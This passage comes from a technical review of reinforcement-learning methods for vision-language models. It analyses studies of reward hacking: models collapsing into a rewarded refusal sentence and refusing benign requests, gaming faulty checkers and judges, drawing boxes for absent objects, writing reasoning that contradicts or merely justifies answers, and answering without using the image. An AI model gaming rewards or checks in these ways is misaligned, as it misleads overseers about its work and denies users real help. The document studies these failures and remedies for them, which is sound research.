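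A judge's score can also become almost useless without any obvious collapse. In *UniVR* (2026), a model reasons through generated visual scenes. Rewarding the whole sequence led to near-perfect scores from a VLM judge, but people who inspected the results still found physical and logical errors, such as wine that poured in impossible ways.

### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues compared three training algorithms on models of 2B, 4B and 8B parameters, using a reward that no developer would use in practice. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned +5. Other responses with "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1, and everything else earned −1, whether the request was risky or not. Responses also lost half a point for every five words beyond the first 15. Cutting an ordinary answer from 75 words to 15 therefore gained 6 points, as much as replacing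 that 15-word answer with the rewarded sentence.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. Across the three model sizes, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the GRPO variant, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO as the safest choice when the reward may be unreliable, because its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards.

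The arithmetic suggests that GRPO may only have been slower. Suppose one of eight responses is the rewarded sentence and the other seven earn −1. GRPO gives the sentence an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, while RLOO gives +6 and −0.86. The signs are the same, but RLOO's advantages are about 2.3 times as large in this group. An adaptive optimiser, the usual choice, cancels part of such a difference in scale. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes the practical difference between RLOO and GRPO as modest with reasonable group sizes.

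The learning curves at 2B fit this explanation. RLOO reached a high reward first, then DAPO, then GRPO. All the runs had two passes through 500 questions, so the comparison may be between models that had fully collapsed into the template and one that was still collapsing. A fully collapsed model fails on every benign request and succeeds on every risky one, so its hacking rate equals the benign share of the test set. If that share was about two thirds, RLOO's nearly constant 67% to 68% was the highest rate possible. Comparing robustness would require testing the algorithms at equal reward or training all the models until they stopped changing.

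The RLOO runs also handled the KL penalty differently, subtracting it from the reward. GRPO applies it separately, after normalisation has shrunk the reward's influence, so the same coefficient can constrain GRPO more. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with size to its separate limits on upward and downward changes in probability. But their settings list a single clip range of 0.2, so the runs may not have used separate limits.

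GRPO can train a model to exploit a flawed reward almost every time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used it to train a text-only model against a faulty checker. After only 320 sampled responses, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. The exploit was already common at the start, with 39% of responses accepted but wrong, so training didn't have to produce it from scratch. An exact refusal sentence is probably much rarer in an untrained policy, which may explain GRPO's slow start in the comparison.

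### What the design leaves open

The researchers limited all responses to 256 tokens and removed fragments of reasoning from the reference responses. The experiments therefore cover short answers and refusals, not the long reasoning for which developers usually train VLMs with GRPO. They cannot show whether a flawed reward leads to sound or unsound reasoning before a correct answer. Every run used a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04, so the experiments also cannot show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the hacking or a weaker one worsened it.

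Yao and colleagues trained only Qwen models, and their judge and reference writer were also Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of text-only work, reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it with examples, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The effect of spurious rewards also depends on the model. When *TTRV* (2025) rewarded InternVL vision-language models at random as a control, their performance did not appear to improve. These findings don't cast doubt on the over-refusal result for Qwen3-VL, but the rates could be very different in other models.

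### An exploit in object detection

The detection experiment by Shen and colleagues avoids several of these problems. The reward error was accidental, but its cause is known, and the evaluation compares the model's boxes with human annotations instead of relying on a model's judgment. Shen and colleagues added between one and three descriptions of absent objects to each training prompt. As described earlier, the model learned to report every object listed in the prompt, because the reward did not penalize boxes for absent ones.

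The model also drew many boxes with identical coordinates, some around real objects and some not, and the reward stayed fairly high. Its responses grew longer throughout training, most of all in a run without a KL penalty. When the test covered all 80 categories, precision dropped from 56.1% before training to 46.0% after. Recall barely changed, from 33.8% to 33.3%, so the extra boxes had not helped the model find more objects.

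The exploit also reduced the model's score on OVDEval, a separate detection benchmark, from 25.5 to 21.7, while the corrected reward raised it to 31.0. On the part that tests detection of celebrities by name, the model scored 13.2 before this training, 10.5 after training with the flawed reward, and 55.0 with the corrected one. The flaw therefore prevented the model from showing, or learning, an ability that the same training data could bring out.

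The correction scales the score by the ratio of true to predicted boxes, so a response with 12 boxes for an image with 3 objects keeps a quarter of its score. With this change to the answer check, the model began to work out which objects were present before it drew any boxes. The new check encouraged this useful way of reasoning even though the reward did not assess the model's written reasoning.

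The correction depends only on the number of boxes. If an image has four objects and the model misses two but predicts two that aren't there, the factor is still 1. The correction also makes extra boxes risky, and the larger models' results reflect this. At 32B, precision rose from 57.3% to 74.0%, but recall rose only from 47.6% to 48.7%. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference between these gains to the model being more conservative.

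### The same reward with different questions

Even an accurate answer check can reward the wrong thing if a model can answer the question without using the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Reward, Different Skills* by keeping the reward fixed and changing the questions. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format. The questions were about points in a coordinate plot, such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Each plot was paired with another that had the same question. In one pair, the lowest point moved from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the answer changed from −1 to 6, and a model that ignored the image could not get both right.

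After 100 steps of GRPO on these questions, a 7B model found and read the right point in 87.5% of cases, up from 42.5%, on plots more crowded than any in training. When the researchers trained with the same images, reward and number of steps but added a caption that answered the question, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds. In the theorem's terms, the caption raised $u$ because a response could now earn the reward without finding the point. This weakened the pressure to use the image, even though the checker made no mistakes.

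Ordinary training questions can have a similar effect over a long run. Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model for 400 steps on a standard set of geometry problems, with the images present throughout. Accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44% in two runs. A separate test asked for the coordinates of a named point and required the right answer on both plots of a pair. The score on this test rose slightly, then fell to about 41%, below the 45.5% measured before training. However, a 7B model trained on geometry problems gained 3.5 points on the same test in a shorter run that kept the image encoder frozen.

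## Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Kancheti and colleagues trained a model with GRPO and an outcome reward. When asked how many giraffes were in a photograph, the model reasoned that there were two but then gave the correct answer, three. They published several similar responses. The response in the bicycle group that reasons to 20 and then answers 30 has the same fault, and the outcome reward still reinforces it.

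### How an answer comes apart from the reasoning

A response consists of reasoning $\tau$ followed by an answer $a$. For an image and question $x$, the model's probability of producing both is

$$\pi(\tau,a\mid x)=\pi(\tau\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,\tau)$$

The second factor depends on both $x$ and $\tau$, so the model can answer from the image and ignore what it has just written.

An outcome reward encourages answers that contradict the reasoning whenever the model's first impression is more reliable than its reasoning. Suppose that on some question the reasoning leads to the right answer 60% of the time and the first impression is right 70% of the time. Following the reasoning then gives an average reward of 0.6 and following the impression gives 0.7, so GRPO shifts the model towards the impression. If the errors of the two are independent, 28% of the responses that follow the impression will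 give a right answer that contradicts the reasoning (0.7 × 0.4).

On spatial questions, a model's written reasoning can easily be less reliable than its answer. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 64.2% on the seven benchmarks that Kancheti and colleagues used when it answered directly, but 59.7% when prompted to reason first. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five models that other groups had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning. When they replaced the reasoning with an empty remark, ViGoRL-Spatial became more accurate on all five benchmarks in the comparison, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. The other four gained on some benchmarks and lost on others.

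A model can also reason correctly and then give a wrong answer. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Video-R1-7B did this in 18.4% of its responses on MMVU, a video reasoning benchmark, and gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in only 2.5%. The 18.4% figure is probably too high, presumably because some wrong reasoning was counted as right. The model's accuracy was 62.9%, so it would have reached about 79% by following its own reasoning, but *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) lists 75.4% for the much stronger GPT-4o.

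The outcome reward penalises a wrong answer that follows right reasoning, but it also penalises the reasoning, as in the last row of the bicycle table. In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025), a model generated four answers from each piece of reasoning, so the reasoning could be given its own advantage. The reasoning's advantage had the opposite sign to the answer's in 25.65% of pairs in trajectory prediction and 24.83% in object detection. Ordinary GRPO draws one answer per piece of reasoning and gives both the same advantage, so it would push the reasoning in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

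### Before and after reinforcement learning

Kancheti and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train their models on about 45,000 reasoning traces that a larger model had produced by tree search. They then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 49,000 questions, using groups of five responses. After fine-tuning, the 7B model's accuracy was 57.7%, and 7.4% of its responses had reasoning that was inconsistent with the answer. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy had risen to 65.1%, but the inconsistency rate had more than tripled to 26.1%.

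The accuracy gain looks large only compared with that starting checkpoint. The final average of 65.2% was just one point above the untrained model's average when it answered directly.

The abstract of the original preprint gives the inconsistency rate of ordinary GRPO as 24.5%, but the body of the paper gives 26.1%. The preprint does not explain the 24.5% figure. The abstract of the COLM 2026 version gives 26.1%, so that is the figure to use.

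Other experiments found smaller changes in the same direction. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers agreed with the reasoning. Agreement fell from 85.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 81.3% after GRPO on MathVista, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU. Human experts who checked 50 responses per benchmark also found less agreement after GRPO, but the difference was only three responses on one benchmark and two on the other.

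Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on spatial and counting questions and likewise found that consistency declined while accuracy rose. They then added misleading captions and misleading beginnings of reasoning to some of the training questions. This made the model more resistant to false captions, but its reasoning still became less consistent with its answers. The measurement seems reliable, since three judge models from different developers all agreed on 89% to 94% of responses in their tests of existing models. The four closed models they tested, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, were much more consistent than the open ones, so training a model to reason about images does not inevitably cause this problem.

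### How Faithful GRPO scores reasoning

Kancheti and colleagues propose Faithful GRPO, which adds three scores to the outcome reward. The first comes from the consistency judge, which does not see the image. It is instructed to accept reasoning that weighs the options and picks the one given as the answer. Reasoning that ends ambiguously counts as inconsistent.

The second score, which the researchers call semantic grounding, is the share of visual claims in the reasoning that are correct. A program splits the reasoning into sentences and discards those that make no claim about the image, such as "Let me look more closely". The VLM judge then marks each remaining sentence, in the context of those before it, as correct, incorrect or not a visual claim.

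The third score, spatial grounding, applies where the training data include annotated boxes. The model has learned to cite the coordinates of the regions it discusses, and a variant of intersection over union measures how well its boxes match the annotations. This score is computed without a judge, so fluent but false descriptions cannot inflate it.

The judge during training was Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and the judge in the evaluation was GPT-5.4. The two models come from different developers, so a policy that had only learned the quirks of the first would be unlikely to get high scores from the second. However, an appendix describes both the consistency judge and the grounding judge as calls to GPT-5.4, and attributes all the reported constraint scores to that setup. The appendix probably covers only the evaluation. If GPT-5.4 had also supplied the training rewards, the evaluation would not be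 independent.

Separate judges can also miss the same errors, and there is little evidence of their accuracy. The paper refers to an appendix for a comparison of the grounding judge with human annotators, but the appendix instead reports near-perfect agreement between two models on whether final answers were correct. Judging final answers is much easier than judging whether a sentence describes a photograph accurately.

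### Constraints in place of fixed weights

The usual way to combine several scores is to add them with fixed weights. The policy can then raise its total reward by giving up consistency for a large enough gain in accuracy. Faithful GRPO instead sets a minimum for the average of each score: 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for semantic grounding and 0.7 for spatial grounding (0.65 in the appendix). Training maximises accuracy subject to these minimums.

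Each constraint $k$ has a multiplier $\lambda_k$, which determines how strongly its score affects training. The multiplier rises while the batch average is below the minimum and falls once it is above. In its standard form, this procedure, called dual ascent, updates the multiplier as follows:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta(\tau_k-\bar R_k))\big)$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the minimum and $\bar R_k$ the batch average. The researchers started each multiplier at 1, capped it at 5 and set $\eta$ to 0.05. If 80% of the responses in a batch are consistent, the multiplier grows by 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.0075. The penalty for sacrificing consistency for accuracy therefore grows until the multiplier reaches its cap. Once the policy meets the minimum, the penalty eases, so the policy also has less incentive to exploit the judge's remaining errors.

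The multipliers change slowly at these settings. If semantic grounding averaged 0.86, its multiplier would take about 890 updates to rise from 1 to its cap. The researchers describe the constraints as hard, but a capped multiplier cannot guarantee that the policy meets the minimum. In the final evaluation, which used different questions and a different judge, semantic grounding was 86.0%, below the 95% minimum.

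The next choice concerns normalisation. Each score gets its own group-relative advantage, and the method adds these up:

$$\hat A_i=\hat A_i^{\text{task}}+\sum_k \lambda_k \hat A_i^{k}$$

Kancheti and colleagues justify this by noting that a score shared by every response in a group cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. It also cancels under separate normalisation, which changes only the scale of the rewards. Suppose the accuracy rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.49 and the grounding scores one of 0.05. If the trainer adds them before normalising, grounding has about a tenth of the influence of accuracy and may have little effect on the policy. Separate normalisation gives the two equal influence when the multiplier is 1. However, it also magnifies trivial differences between scores, as with thinking rewards, and here this can happen even in groups with both right and wrong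 answers.

The consistency and semantic grounding scores apply only to responses with correct answers. Otherwise, a policy could earn credit for wrong answers with consistent reasoning. For example, a group of five responses might include three correct ones, one of which has reasoning that contradicts its answer, and two wrong ones with consistent reasoning. If all five received a consistency score and the multiplier had risen to 3, each wrong response would have a task advantage of −1.22 and a consistency advantage of +0.50. Its total advantage would be −1.22 + 3 × 0.50 = +0.28, so training would reinforce the wrong answer.

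With the restriction, if the consistency average covers only the three correct responses, the wrong responses stay at −1.22 whatever the multiplier. At a multiplier of 1, the two consistent correct responses get +1.52 each, and the contradictory one gets −0.60. The giraffe response would therefore lose probability despite its correct answer, provided the group contained a better one.

The spatial score has no such restriction, so wrong answers can earn it. Well-placed boxes are worth reinforcing even when the answer is wrong.

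### Results and simpler alternatives

The figures below are averages for the 7B model over the seven benchmarks, which contain about 6,300 questions on topics such as depth, direction and counting.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Scores added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Faithful GRPO, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
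| Faithful GRPO, fixed multipliers | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Faithful GRPO, full method | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The semantic grounding score rose from 72.7% with ordinary GRPO to 86.0% with the full method. The drop in inconsistency is far too large to be chance. It also goes beyond what training scored, because about a third of the model's answers were still wrong, and training never scored the consistency of wrong answers. The model seems to have learned to answer in line with its reasoning in general.

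Adding the scores removed more than four fifths of the inconsistency and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. With $r$ for a correct answer, $c$ for consistency, $f$ for format and $g$ for grounding, the additive reward was $(r+rc+fg)/3$ and the multiplicative one was $(rc+fg)/2$. The multiplicative version gives a right answer no credit for being right if the reasoning contradicts it. On a hard question where no response is both right and consistent, its first term is zero for the whole group and provides no guidance, which may explain why this version lost accuracy. Its high inconsistency is harder to explain, since consistency adds half a point to a correct answer's reward, compared with a third of a point in the additive version. Only one run of each was reported, so instability in training is a possible cause.

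The simple rewards and the full method also differ in more than normalisation. Judging by the notation, the two simple rewards used spatial grounding without the sentence judge. The fixed-multiplier result suggests that the adaptive multipliers contributed less than the rest of the method, which is consistent with how slowly they change.

The two-point accuracy gain over ordinary GRPO is uneven across benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on MindCube, which asks about scenes shown in several images, and this accounts for more than half of the average gain. It rose by 3.9 points on OmniSpatial but fell by 0.7 on MMVP and 1.3 on SAT-Real. MindCube and OmniSpatial were also where ordinary GRPO produced inconsistent reasoning most often, at rates of 57.1% and 44.0%. This supports the researchers' claim that faithful reasoning leads to better answers, although seven benchmarks is a small sample.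 On three of the seven, the fully trained model was still less accurate than the untrained model answering directly. The 3B model gained 1.1 points over ordinary GRPO.

### A consistency bonus without a judge

Chen, Ge and colleagues attribute inconsistency partly to the KL penalty. The penalty applies to every token, and the reasoning has many more tokens than the answer, so they argue that it keeps the reasoning close to the original model's while the answer is free to change. In one example, the early reasoning resembled the untrained model's and suggested moving a golf ball to the tee, but the answer was to hit the ball with the club.

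They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about first-person videos, in which the model has to choose the next action in a task. Their benchmark, SEED-Bench-R1, has three levels. The first uses kitchens like those in the training data, the second uses new kitchens, and the third adds new tasks, such as hobbies and work.

Their method, GRPO-CARE, drops the KL penalty and instead uses the reference model to compute a bonus for consistency. The reference model starts as a copy of the policy. Every ten steps, the trainer replaces its weights with a weighted average of 99.5% the reference model's weights and 0.5% the current policy's. After 1,000 steps, the original weights would still make up about 61% of the reference model. For each response whose accuracy is at least the group's average, the trainer gives the reference model the video, the question and the policy's reasoning, and records the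 average probability it assigns to the tokens of the policy's answer. If the reasoning supports the answer, this probability should be high.

The trainer caps the probability at 0.95. A response earns a bonus of half its accuracy reward if its capped probability is at least the average for the selected responses minus 0.01. For example, three correct responses with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.60 become 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 after the cap. The threshold is 0.823, so the first two earn 1.5 and the third earns 1.0.

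Each part of this design helps prevent an exploit. Since the bonus is a fraction of the accuracy reward, coherent arguments for wrong answers get no bonus. The cap removes the incentive to keep making the answer more predictable. Comparing responses within a group helps because the reference model might predict the answer from the video alone. Every response in the group has the same video, so most of the difference in probability must come from the reasoning. The margin gives responses with nearly equal probabilities the same bonus, which cancels out, so trivial differences have no effect.

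| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with KL penalty | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus proportional to probability | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
| Reference model answers again | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

The first three columns show accuracy, and all figures are percentages. GRPO-CARE beat ordinary GRPO by 6.7 points on the hardest level and raised consistency by 24.5 points. The 24.5% in the Faithful GRPO preprint matches this only by coincidence. The 2026 conference version of *GRPO-CARE* reports the same two gains and finds that the trained models also do better on text-only reasoning.

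Removing the KL penalty accounts for 4.6 of the 6.7 points gained in accuracy and 12.1 of the 24.5 points gained in consistency, and the bonus accounts for the rest. This fits the argument that the penalty was part of the problem, but the penalty cannot be the whole cause, because Kancheti and colleagues used a small KL coefficient (0.001 in the main text and 0.01 in the appendix) and inconsistency still tripled.

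In the most consistent variant, the reference model generated a fresh answer from the policy's reasoning, and the policy earned a bonus if that answer was right. This variant was not the most accurate, and Chen, Ge and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to the randomness of sampling.

GPT-4.1 evaluated whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer, while the training signal came from the probabilities of a Qwen model. The evaluation and the training signal therefore used different models and different types of measure, which separates them more cleanly than in Faithful GRPO. However, the comparison includes no consistency rate for the model before training, so it cannot show how much of the inconsistency GRPO introduced.

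Huang and colleagues tried a check that uses no model other than the policy. The policy answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with the options reordered and its original reasoning in place. It earns the highest reward only if both answers are correct and agree. Consistency on MathVista rose to 87.5%, and average accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematics. However, because the image is still available the second time, a model can pass the check by ignoring its reasoning and recognising the right option from the image.

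### Consistent and still unsound

A consistency score doesn't penalize false premises, such as the double misreading in the bicycle group. After training with Faithful GRPO, the model's reasoning on MindCube seldom contradicted its answers, but only 60.1% of its visual claims were correct (up from 37.3%), and it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Consistency can make a model easier to mislead. Zhao and colleagues began the models' reasoning with a false statement and let them continue. The models that lost the least accuracy were also the least consistent, because they stated or accepted the falsehood but still answered correctly. More consistent models tended to follow the false reasoning to a wrong answer. Making the answer depend on the reasoning helps only if the reasoning is at least as good as the model's first impression.

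A grounding score addresses false premises, but because it is an average over sentences, a model can raise it by repeating a safe observation. Kancheti and colleagues say in one place that the judge marks repeated claims incorrect, but their printed prompt instructs it not to penalise repetition. In their published example of good reasoning about the giraffes, the model states the count of three at least four times. The model may have learned this style from its supervised training data, so the repetition is not proof of an exploit.

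The harder problem is reasoning written to fit an answer the model has already chosen. A model can remove a contradiction by changing its answer to follow the reasoning or by changing its reasoning to support the answer, and a consistency reward gives both the same score. When the original answer was right, only changing the reasoning preserves accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly under Faithful GRPO, so much of the change was probably in the reasoning. The new reasoning may be better at leading the model to the answer, or only better at justifying it.

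Mohammadi, Kozak and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, note that text-only models can produce coherent but misleading justifications that do not reflect how they reached the answer. Zhao and colleagues say their own measure tests whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, not whether the reasoning caused it. Higher grounding scores don't show causation either, because a model that has already counted three giraffes can easily write true sentences about them.

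A more direct test would be to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Zhao and colleagues did roughly this with their false beginnings, but Kancheti and colleagues report no such test of Faithful GRPO. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model with a consistency reward, which brought its answers and reasoning back into agreement. When they kept that reward and added misleading captions and false beginnings to the training data, training became unstable and risked collapsing into shortcuts, and the model gained little resistance to misleading text.

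## Answers that do not depend on the image

A response may earn full marks for consistency and grounding under Faithful GRPO even if the model would have written it without the image. With some training data, an outcome reward encourages responses that do not depend on the image.

### How guessing earns the reward

*Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO* (Huang, Dai and colleagues) gives an example from geometry. Points A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O, angle AOB is 110°, and the question asks for angle ACB. The drawing shows C on the shorter arc between A and B, so the answer is 125°. The trained model answered 55°, half of 110°, which would be correct if C were on the longer arc, as it is in the usual drawing.

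Suppose, using invented figures, that C is on the longer arc in 85% of such training questions, and that a model locates C correctly from the drawing 80% of the time. Always answering with half the central angle then earns an average reward of 0.85, while using the drawing earns 0.80. GRPO would therefore reinforce answering without the drawing, even though every stored answer is correct. Using the drawing earns more once the model reads it correctly more than 85% of the time, but a model that has stopped using drawings gets little practice at reading them.

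The researchers tested Qwen2-VL-7B with and without images during GRPO training and found that accuracy without images rose as training continued. They suspect that the text of many training questions describes the whole problem. If so, part of the rise may not indicate a problem, because a model that gets better at geometry will solve more of those questions from the text alone.

They tried two remedies. The first was to remove the answer options from the training questions, so that the model could not pick the right one by chance. This raised accuracy on three geometry test sets by 2.7 to 4.9 points. The second works only at test time. The model predicts each token twice, with the image and without it, and the method exaggerates the difference between the two scores:

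$$z = z_{\text{image}} + 0.8\,(z_{\text{image}} - z_{\text{no image}})$$

Say "55" scores 2.0 with the image and 3.0 without it, while "125" scores 1.5 with the image and 0.5 without it. The correction lowers the score for "55" to 1.2 and raises the score for "125" to 2.3, so the answer changes from "55" to "125". The correction added about one point to average accuracy, but it leaves the trained habit in place.

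### Removing the image

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, tested trained models with the image removed or replaced by a black or white rectangle. A model trained with GRPO lost very little accuracy. One trained with DAPO improved, by 3.5% on MathVista. The researchers call such models blind reasoners and describe the result as reward hacking.

The result is partly due to the benchmarks. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, point out that some MathVista questions describe in words what the image contains, so answering them without the image is not a flaw in the model. Attributing the result to the reward also requires knowing how well the model did without images before training. The paired plots that Ye and colleagues used are a stronger test, because a model cannot pass it without seeing the images.

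### Shuffled video frames

Researchers usually run blind tests after training, but Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, measured dependence on the visual input throughout a run. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a GRPO-style method on questions about videos, with the vision encoder frozen. At many checkpoints, the model answered 640 five-option questions about the order or progression of events, all from outside the training set. It answered each question once with the video intact and once with the frames in random order. The visual-hacking score is the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling. Random answers to the shuffled videos would give a score of about 0.2.

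The score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at 0.91. In a second run with another random seed, the score rose over the same steps and reached 0.90.

Xu then added a penalty to the reward:

$$r = 0.9a + 0.1f - \lambda h,\qquad h = a\cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat y_{\text{shuffled}} = \hat y_{\text{clean}}]$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the required format, $h$ is 1 only if the answer is correct and unchanged by shuffling, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The table gives the levels at which each run settled. Its last column is the accuracy minus the share of answers that were both correct and unchanged by shuffling.

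| $\lambda$ | Score | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

With $\lambda$ at 1, the score rose to about 0.89 and later fell to 0.67. With $\lambda$ at 2, it fell sooner but fluctuated more.

To test timing, Xu took checkpoints from the unpenalised run and trained each for 50 more steps with $\lambda$ at 1. This lowered the score to 0.60 when the extra training began before the jump, brought it to 0.74–0.78 when it began during the jump, and left it at 0.78–0.88 when it began afterwards. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervention. In a probe of the model's internal activations, the penalty appeared to affect mostly the middle layers, but the differences were within sampling noise.

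### Did the model stop watching?

Xu's title claims more than the measurement supports. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model can look closely at the video and still give the same answer. Suppose a question asks what a girl did after she picked up a ball, and the options are throwing it and four activities that never appear in the video. A model that recognises the throw doesn't need to know the order of events. An accuracy of 0.82 on five-option questions would be high for a model that ignored the video. A run with blank frames would show whether the model uses the video, but Xu used only shuffling.

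The score was also high before the jump, with three quarters of the answers unchanged by shuffling, and the jump added about 15 points. Some of that rise could come from the model becoming more accurate or more confident, since confident answers are less likely to change. This is hard to check because Xu reports accuracy at the final levels but not before the jump.

Accuracy fell by 27 points between the weakest and strongest settings, while the score fell by 43. Xu takes the gap to mean that the penalty removed lucky guesses and left a substantial set of answers grounded in the video. By the study's own measure, though, that set is small, because more than two thirds of the 55% of answers that were still correct at $\lambda=2$ did not change with shuffling. The share of answers that were correct and changed with shuffling rose by 13 points, while the share that were correct and unchanged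 fell by 40.

The penalty formula may also explain the lost accuracy. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, while a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling earns $1-\lambda$, which is 0 at Xu's weaker setting and −1 at the stronger one. At both settings, and at any $\lambda$ above 0.9, the wrong answer therefore earns more than such a correct answer.

How much this matters depends on the probability $q$ that the model also gets the shuffled version right. If $q$ doesn't depend on the model's answer to the intact video, a correct answer earns $1-\lambda q$ on average. On a question where order is irrelevant, $q$ might be 0.8, so a correct answer would earn 0.2 at $\lambda=1$, barely more than a wrong one, and −0.6 at $\lambda=2$. The stronger penalty would train the model to get such questions wrong even if it had processed the video properly. A $\lambda$ of 0.3 or 0.5 would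 have been more informative, because a correct answer would always have earned more than a wrong one.

The timing result also has a weakness. The main run at $\lambda=1$ had the penalty from its first step, yet its score still climbed to 0.89, so an early penalty does not always prevent the jump. That run's score later fell, but it had 150 steps in which to do so, whereas the late intervention had 50.

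GRPO's normalisation may explain why late penalties work slowly. Once nearly all the responses to a question are correct and stay correct after shuffling, they all receive the same penalty, so it cancels. The penalty can change the policy only through groups that still contain other kinds of response, and there are fewer of these groups after the jump. If this explanation is right, sampling more varied responses might help as much as intervening early.

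Xu calls the work a detailed case study of one model and does not claim that the exact steps or levels will carry over. Each penalty strength and starting point had one run, and the second seed covered only 80 steps without a penalty. The jump is fairly well supported, but the dose response is based on three points, and the critical window is the least well supported finding.

### When reasoning drifts from the image

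A model may also use the image at first and lose track of it later. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three trained reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off or declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

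The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the errors of one model, Vision-R1. GPT-5 attributed 55% of the errors to misperception and 33% to faulty logic. The researchers report that stopping earlier could recover 32% of the perception errors, but in their introduction they refer to a majority. The two statements agree if the 32% is a share of all errors, because it would then be 59% of the perception errors.

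Both figures are generous because an error counts as recoverable if any earlier stopping point gives the right answer, so the model has many chances. Five independent guesses among four options would include the right one 76% of the time. The model's answers at successive points are far from independent, but chance must account for some of the recoveries, and the researchers call the measure loose.

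Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to visual forgetting. In an example from MathVerse, the share of the model's attention on the image fell almost to zero as the reasoning got longer. Part of any such fall occurs simply because there is more text. If attention were spread evenly over 1,000 image tokens and all the text, the image's share would drop from 91% after 100 text tokens to 50% after 1,000. Their interventions are better evidence. Showing the image again at four points in the reasoning improved final accuracy by about 1.5%, and inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" also helped. The model had evidently lost something that showing the image again could restore, though the effect was small.

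VAPO, a training remedy for this problem, tests the model's perception of the image as it reasons. GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each training image without seeing the question. The trainer cuts the response off at 20 random points, adds a claim at each and records whether the model judges it correctly. Later judgements count for more, and the last has about 4.5 times the weight of the first. Responses with a correct answer earn a bonus equal to 0.1 times the weighted share of correct judgements.

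The bonus is small compared with the reward for a correct answer, but when every answer in a group is correct, the bonus alone determines the advantages. It could then favour short reasoning, which gives the model less time to forget. Restricting the bonus to correct answers is meant to prevent this kind of exploit. The restriction does stop the model from sacrificing accuracy for brevity, but the bonus could still favour short correct responses over long ones.

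VAPO-Thinker-7B averaged 51.1% on six mathematical benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. Vision-R1 was trained differently, so this isn't a clean comparison. In a better one, average accuracy rose as the number of interruptions increased from zero, which is ordinary GRPO, to 20. The bonus shows that the model can still answer questions about the image halfway through its reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning uses that ability.

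### Rewarding a response that needs the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues address the dependence more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, examined 200 of its errors by hand and traced 67% to misperception. Their method, PAPO, compares the probability of each response given the full image $I$ with its probability given a copy $I_{\text{mask}}$ in which 60% of the patches are hidden:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})}$$

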